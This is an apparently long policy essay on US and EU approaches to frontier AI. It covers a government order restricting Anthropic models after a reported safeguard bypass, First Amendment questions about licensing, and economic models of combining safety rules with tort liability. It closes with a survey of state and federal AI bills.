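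### Two accounts of the danger

According to the government's side, as told by former White House adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. He portrayed Anthropic as caring more about keeping a consumer product on sale than about safety. The government kept restricting Fable 5 even after it allowed some access to Mythos 5, which suggests that it still worried about making the underlying technology widely available.

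Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software weaknesses that other companies' public models could also find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details. Before the release, government testers and outside specialists had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. After the controls ended, Anthropic said that testers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

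Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because neither the letter nor Amazon's report is public. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, it is a strong argument against the order, since an attacker could have used one of them instead. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and it had a lot to lose. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards might also matter more than the same gap in a weaker model's, because somebody might find a way to widen it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, as better than any other model at exploiting software.

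### Was this licensing?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. No single step created a licensing system, but Conner thinks the steps together amount to one, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches much the same conclusion and calls the result "de facto involuntary licensing".

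The administration insists that the framework is voluntary. At an event on the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The executive order only partly supports this denial. Section 3(c) limits what section 3 authorises, but section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers untouched and gives developers no right to enforce the order in court. So although the order didn't create a licence requirement, it didn't protect Anthropic from one. If lawyers are right about the June letter, it literally imposed a licence requirement, because Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to serve foreign users.

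GPT-5.6 is a harder case. A request works like a licence if the developer expects to be punished for refusing, and OpenAI agreed without finding out whether it would be. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 and had then lost two models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree even if nobody threatened it. But Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. GPT-5.6 is also the only model whose general release officials are known to have delayed in advance, so the public record supports Conner's description of June better than it supports the idea of an established system.

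| | Drug approval | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Probably export-control law | None announced |
| When officials acted | Before sale | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Published standard | Yes | No | No |
| Time to clearance | About 10 months for a standard drug | 18 days | 12 days |
| How to contest it | Hearing and appeal | Very limited court review | No formal decision to appeal |

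The order on Fable 5 was more like a product recall than drug approval, because the public already had the model. The government was still exercising control before harm, since nobody had reported an injury.

### Would a licensing law violate free speech?

Congress could supply the missing legal basis. *Governing AI R&D* concludes that only Congress could, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance. An earlier Just Security article predicted that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. But a licensing law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

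The argument against licensing is that releasing a model is a kind of publication, so requiring permission is a prior restraint. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court decided in 1996 that the program's source code was speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Bernstein's case is an obvious precedent for Anthropic's, because in both the government used export controls to decide who could have a piece of software.

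People also use AI models to write and to find information, so withdrawing a model can restrict what they say and read. An official who can delay a release without giving reasons could use that power to influence the model's answers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials could ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Conner similarly fears that officials could secretly make demands about a model's content before allowing its release.

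Supporters of licensing can reply that Bernstein's case is a weak precedent. The appeals panel limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read, and excluded code that only machines read. The appeals court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the case ended without a final decision. *Governing AI R&D* argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, and the text people produce with it, but not the weights. A licence based on a model's hacking ability also regulates what the model can do, not which opinions it expresses, so it is much easier to defend than a licence based on political answers, as China's partly is.

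Some licensing could survive even if releasing a model counts as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. The June letter included none of these protections. A statute could easily include deadlines and quick hearings, but the burden of proof is a harder problem because approval regulation puts it on the developer. Courts have been less strict about the burden of proof for licences that don't judge the content of speech, so the result could depend on whether a judge sees a hacking test as a judgement about content.

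*Governing AI R&D* predicts fewer problems under the constitutional right to due process but advises legislators to specify what right a developer has to build or release a model and when that right begins.

### What one summer can show about prior control

The government acted much faster than the courts did that summer. Anthropic withdrew its models within hours of the letter, while the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack came ten weeks after the attack. Officials also changed course within weeks. But they were fast partly because they skipped steps that a licensing law would normally require, such as publishing a standard and giving reasons, so a lawful system would probably be slower.

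Officials also had wide discretion. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the system "almost vibes-based". Because there was no standard to meet, the controls gave companies a reason to keep officials happy but little guidance on which safeguards to build.

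One argument for some secrecy is that if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn something. That doesn't explain why the definition of a covered model, or the way a developer can challenge a decision, should also be secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats companies equally.

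The June order covered only Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials can offer the innocent explanation that they had a specific report about Fable 5 and Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model. The public evidence doesn't show whether they acted for that reason or because of the dispute, and a published standard would have helped both the government and Anthropic. The framework raises a similar problem because, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. They would have less time than the large companies to prepare for the rules.

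The effect on cooperation is mixed. The order didn't start government testing, since Anthropic and OpenAI had let government testers examine their models since 2024. But after the controls ended, Anthropic promised the testers earlier access to its most capable models, help from its staff, and computing power for their research. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government early access to a model. These steps may be evidence that a credible threat makes developers cooperate more. The order might also make researchers hesitate to report flaws, because within days of Amazon's researchers finding one, a company in which Amazon is a major investor had lost its two best models.

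The episode provides almost no evidence about whether licensing prevents disasters. Nobody knows whether an attacker would have used Fable 5 successfully if it had stayed online. Without a published standard, it is also impossible to judge whether officials were right to restrict it. RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, but a delay of less than three weeks is too short to test that.

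The episode also does not show that licensing must be secret or arbitrary. Drug regulators have considerable discretion too, but a statute requires them to hear the company and explain a refusal. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. Those rules would probably have prevented some of what went wrong in June, but officials would still have needed a way to judge how dangerous Fable 5 was.

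## How can prior rules and liability work together?

Governments often apply both prior rules and liability to the same danger, as they do with medicines. Even if an official had cleared Fable 5 for release, somebody would still have had to decide who pays when a hacker uses it against a hospital. Yet Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) complained in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that most economists treated the two as alternatives.

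### When nobody knows what a court will call careful

Shavell argued for using both prior rules and liability because some firms can't pay for the harm they cause or might escape a lawsuit. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the firm can pay in full and that victims always sue. The problem in their model is that the firm must choose its precautions before it knows how much care a court will demand.

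The firm spends C(x) on a level of care x, which leaves expected harm of A(x). R(x) is the chance that a court will later decide that x was too little. Under negligence the firm pays damages only in that case, so it minimises

C(x) + A(x)R(x)

Society would want the firm to choose the level of care, x, that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, C(x) + A(x). The firm expects to pay for harm only some of the time, so it gains too little from reducing the harm and has a reason to take too little care. But extra care also improves its chance of winning in court, which saves it money without making anybody safer and can push it to take too much.

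When courts are fairly predictable, a firm takes too much care, because a little more greatly improves its chances of avoiding liability. It takes too little when courts are very unpredictable, because more care hardly changes those chances. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of little. Frontier AI is much closer to genetic engineering, since American courts have barely begun to decide how much testing a developer owes the public.

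Suppose a developer could cause a $50 billion disaster and can choose among four levels of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Basic | $100m | 1.2% | $600m | $700m |
| Full | $400m | 0.5% | $250m | $650m |
| Extra | $500m | 0.4% | $200m | $700m |

The full set is best for society. But suppose the developer thinks a court is equally likely to demand any of the four levels. With the basic set, it would lose in court half the time, so it expects to pay $300 million in damages on top of the $100 million for the set, or $400 million in total. The full set would cost it $462.5 million in total, so it buys the basic one.

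Now suppose a law requires the basic set. Courts can no longer accept less, so the developer considers the three remaining levels equally likely. The table shows how much the developer would expect to spend on safeguards and damages combined.

| Required by law | Basic | Full | Extra | Developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $400m | $462.5m | $500m | Basic |
| Basic set | $500m | $483m | $500m | Full |
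| Full set | Not allowed | $525m | $500m | Extra |

Requiring only the basic set by law leads the developer to buy the full set, while requiring the full set leads to waste. Kolstad and colleagues therefore agree with Shavell that a prior standard should normally be lower when liability operates alongside it. They also find that a prior standard makes things worse if firms already take too much care because they fear the courts.

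The result depends on the developer believing that a court might require more than the law does. If courts accepted compliance as enough, the basic set would cost $100 million in total, and the developer would do nothing beyond it.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* also has a gap in its original proof, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) repaired in a comment. The formula multiplies the chance of losing in court by the average harm, but a court may be more likely to demand extra care when the harm was unusually large. The proof works if courts award the damages expected beforehand, and if whatever sways the court doesn't affect the chance of an accident.

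### When one of them is redundant

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, makes the more basic objection that liability is unnecessary if the regulator knows the best level of care and can enforce it. In the AI example, a law requiring the full set would work perfectly even if developers could not be sued.

Schmitz's own model resembles Shavell's in setting one standard for every firm, but its courts raise damages to make up for injurers who escape liability. In this model, if all firms have the same wealth, combining a rule with liability is never better than using the better of the two alone. Liability makes firms careful up to a level that depends on what they can pay. If a rule requires less care than that, it only burdens the firms that pose little danger. If it requires more, liability has no further effect.

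Combining prior rules with liability can help when firms differ in wealth, because the rules control the poorer firms and the threat of damages controls the richer ones. AI developers range from Anthropic, with its $146.6 billion, to start-ups that could not pay for one serious accident. On this reasoning, prior rules matter most for developers with little money. The American statutes do nearly the opposite, placing their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

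A fair defence of the statutes is that Schmitz assumes a firm's wealth is unrelated to the harm it could cause, whereas so far the richest AI companies have mostly built the most capable models. That defence will weaken as training gets cheaper. And in a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, even Anthropic could not pay for all the harm, so liability adds little to whatever the rule achieves.

*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine prior rules with liability. Negligence liability alone can be inefficient when compensation can only be partial, as with death or serious injury, and potential victims can change their own exposure to the risk. This applies more to people who choose to use a chatbot than to the hospital patient, who could not avoid Heron.

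A modest rule can also make liability work on a developer with limited funds. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007) point out in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* that serious neglect may cost such a company less than proper care, even though slight neglect would cost it more. Suppose a developer has only $15 billion, victims are certain to sue, and courts predictably demand full safeguards. Suppose also that partial safeguards cost $300 million and leave a 0.8% chance of disaster.

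| Safeguards | Cost | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300m | $300m |
| Basic | $100m | $180m | $280m |
| Partial | $300m | $120m | $420m |
| Full | $400m | $0 | $400m |

Without a legal minimum, the developer buys the basic set. If the law requires at least the partial set, the full set becomes the cheapest choice because it removes the duty to pay damages. The regulator only has to rule out the worst sets and doesn't need to know exactly which one is best.

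With liability in place, the fine can also be smaller. An expected fine of just over $120 million would move this developer from the basic set to the full one. Without liability, getting the developer to buy even the partial set would take an expected fine of more than $300 million. Both figures are far above the $1 million that California's S.B. 53 allows for each violation.

This method doesn't work under strict liability when safeguards affect only the chance of a disaster and not its size. The full set of safeguards would then leave the developer with $75 million in expected damages, for a total cost of $475 million, so the developer would stop at the partial set. The method can fail in the same way under negligence if courts excuse a careless developer for accidents that proper care wouldn't have prevented.

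### What obeying or breaking a rule means in court

In most American states, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. The claimant still has to show that the breach caused the harm. German courts are a little more lenient and let the defendant argue that it was careful despite the breach.

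Obeying the rule normally counts only as evidence of care, so a jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Lawyers often justify this by presuming that legislators meant to set a minimum, but De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci think that doesn't explain why legislators would want only a minimum. In their model, a minimum is enough because the rule prevents gross neglect and the courts deal with the rest.

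Legislators can go further and make compliance a complete defence, so a company that obeyed the rule can't be held liable. Whether they do matters most when a developer knows about a danger the rule missed.

Suppose the law had required Larkspur to test Heron against a list of known software weaknesses, and Heron had passed. The testers' memo warned that Heron could also find new weaknesses in hospital systems. Limiting Heron to vetted customers for three months would have cost $20 million and prevented $50 million of expected harm by removing a 5% chance of a $1 billion attack.

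| Effect of the rule | Larkspur's position after the attack | Expected damages it avoids by acting on the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Breach counts as negligence | It broke no rule, so victims must prove carelessness in the ordinary way | Depends on their chance of proving it |
| Compliance is evidence of care | The jury weighs the test result against the memo | $40m if victims would win 80% of the time |
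| Compliance bars the claim | Victims lose, whatever the memo says | $0 |

Most American courts apply the first two rules together, which gives Larkspur good reason to restrict Heron. Under a complete defence, Larkspur would save nothing by spending the $20 million, and it would have less reason to look for dangers that the official test doesn't cover.

A respectable argument for a complete defence is that if the regulator is better than a jury at deciding how much risk is acceptable, letting the jury overrule the regulator makes companies too cautious. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci trace this view to 1980s work by Peter Huber and W. Kip Viscusi. It is more convincing for a drug that an agency has studied for months than for Heron, because Larkspur knew something that the people who wrote the test didn't.

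If a defence applied only to developers that had told the regulator everything they knew, Larkspur would at least have a reason to hand over the memo. Michigan passed a similar law for medicines in 1995, protecting makers of federally approved drugs from liability unless they had misled or bribed the regulator. The state repealed that law in 2023.

### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball's plan for private certifiers would encourage developers to volunteer for certification by protecting those that earn it from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Ball compares these developers to a telephone company, which doesn't have to compensate people whom a caller defrauds.

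A developer would lose the protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's tests led to. Ball also suggests legislators could weaken or remove the protection for very large disasters. If a certifier lost its licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection, which gives developers some reason to avoid the most lenient certifier.

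Under this plan, the hospital patient's family would have to show that ignoring the memo was reckless or grossly negligent. If a court thought Larkspur had only been careless, the family would get nothing under the plan. The warehouse company might do better, because its freezers failed when Heron did something no customer had asked for.

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a more generous version of the same bargain. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored it, hoped to become a certifier itself, and Ball was then a fellow there. Certification would have protected everyone involved with an AI model against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

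The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical company that buys a certified system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee warned that companies would have an incentive not to examine a certified product, because problems they didn't know about could not make their misconduct intentional. It also feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for customers.

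Supporters argued that AI changes too fast for an ordinary agency to keep up with and that independent experts could update their standards more easily. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that developers didn't need a special defence to benefit from good standards, because courts could already treat compliance as a sign of care.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Victims could overcome it with evidence. The presumption would have changed little for a family that had the memo, because claimants have to prove carelessness anyway, but it might have hurt a family whose lawyers hadn't yet obtained any documents.

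Even this presumption disappeared from the bill in 2026, as successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The final law, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, gives California until 2028 to set up a system for designating independent organisations that assess AI models. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary.

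Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), although neither appears to protect developers from lawsuits.

Developers can presumably still show a jury a good assessment, but a bad one would not necessarily prove negligence. Under the version of SB 813 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in *SB 813* (2026), failing to meet one of the new standards would not create liability by itself.

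### A shield for the largest disasters

Illinois's SB 3444 offered developers protection from liability on easier terms. A frontier developer with a published safety plan would not have been liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) notes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the bill had no means of enforcing the plan.

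The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses nearly the same thresholds as SB 3444 but does the opposite, making developers strictly liable for disasters of that size. SB 3444 would also have given developers a financial reason to avoid some safeguards. A careless developer would owe $900 million for an accident that did that much damage, but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. A safeguard that reduced the larger accident to the smaller one would leave the developer owing $900 million in damages, on top of the price of the safeguard.

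OpenAI backed the bill, saying its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter when a company's activity is highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intention or recklessness holds developers to a very low standard.

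Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said that a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Anthropic still holds this position, at least in principle. According to Cimino, a developer could follow the rules in Anthropic's October draft and still be sued.

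SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. In May, Illinois legislators passed SB 315 instead, with support from both companies, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. SB 315 requires audits and doesn't offer immunity in return.

### How the main statutes divide the work

California's SB 1047, the most ambitious American AI bill to reach a governor, would have required developers to have a safety plan before training a model and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed an official's approval in advance. They would have decided whether the risk was reasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision in court.

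SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set its largest penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. The quality of a developer's safety plan would have been relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care, but not conclusive. The Senate Judiciary Committee later described SB 1047 as setting a floor and the original SB 813 as setting a ceiling.

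S.B. 53, which replaced it in 2025, mostly punishes failures to disclose. A developer can be penalized up to $1 million for publishing a false statement, hiding an incident or breaking its own safety framework, even if nobody gets hurt. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, a vague promise is safer for them than a precise one. It is harder to break a promise to "manage" hacking risks than a promise to limit a model like Heron to vetted customers, which is easy to check and which a victim's lawyer could use against the developer.

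New York's RAISE Act works much the same way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, reports any significant departures from the law, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The state's attorney general can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. The audit need not come before a release, so a developer could sell a model for most of a year before the next audit. But an auditor's report that Larkspur had ignored its own procedures would help the patient's family if they could get it.

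The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find and letting the European Commission restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion.

The Act leaves compensation to other laws. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Meeting the requirements doesn't normally defeat a claim.

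In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would combine more of these tools. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would also override state AI laws, and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

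| Law or bill | Duty before release | Power to block | Trigger for main penalties | Effect on private claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Safety plan; no release at unreasonable risk | A court, if the attorney general asked | Violation causing harm or an imminent threat | Kept existing claims |
| California S.B. 53 (in force) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | None | Breach of disclosure duties or of the developer's own framework | Keeps existing claims |
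| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework | None | Breach of disclosure and reporting duties | Keeps existing claims |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; yearly audit from 2028 | None | Breach of the statute | Keeps existing claims |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Evaluate and reduce serious risks | European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Intentional or negligent breach | A breach may help prove a defect |
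| US Senate draft (stalled) | Design to prevent catastrophic risks | Government, subject to court challenge | Not published | May bar some state claims |

### When federal law overrides state lawsuits

The Senate negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how overriding state AI laws would affect lawsuits. This matters because most American tort law is state law. Congress could replace California's and New York's reporting rules without affecting an injured person's right to sue, or it could remove that right too.

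The Supreme Court's decisions on medical products show that whether federal approval blocks lawsuits can depend on the wording of the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a catheter that had burst during heart treatment. The federal law on medical devices forbids states to add safety "requirements" to those for an approved device. The Court held that this word covers the duties that judges enforce in tort cases, so the patient's claims failed. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court upheld an award of more than $6 million to a musician who had lost an arm after a drug injection. Federal regulators had approved the drug's label, but the law on prescription drugs had no clause like the one for devices.

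If the Senate bill barred states from imposing "requirements" on frontier models, a court could therefore dismiss the hospital patient's case even if the bill never mentioned lawsuits. The new federal duty of care might not help the family either, because only the government could enforce it against Larkspur unless the bill let private people do so.

A clause preserving common-law claims would reduce this danger but might not remove it. The federal law on car safety says meeting a standard doesn't exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still rejected a claim over a missing airbag, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection. A law on frontier AI would be clearer if it also said that its standards are minimums and that courts may require more.

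The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, when the two senators leading them ruled out committee action before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up the bill until the short session after the election. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.
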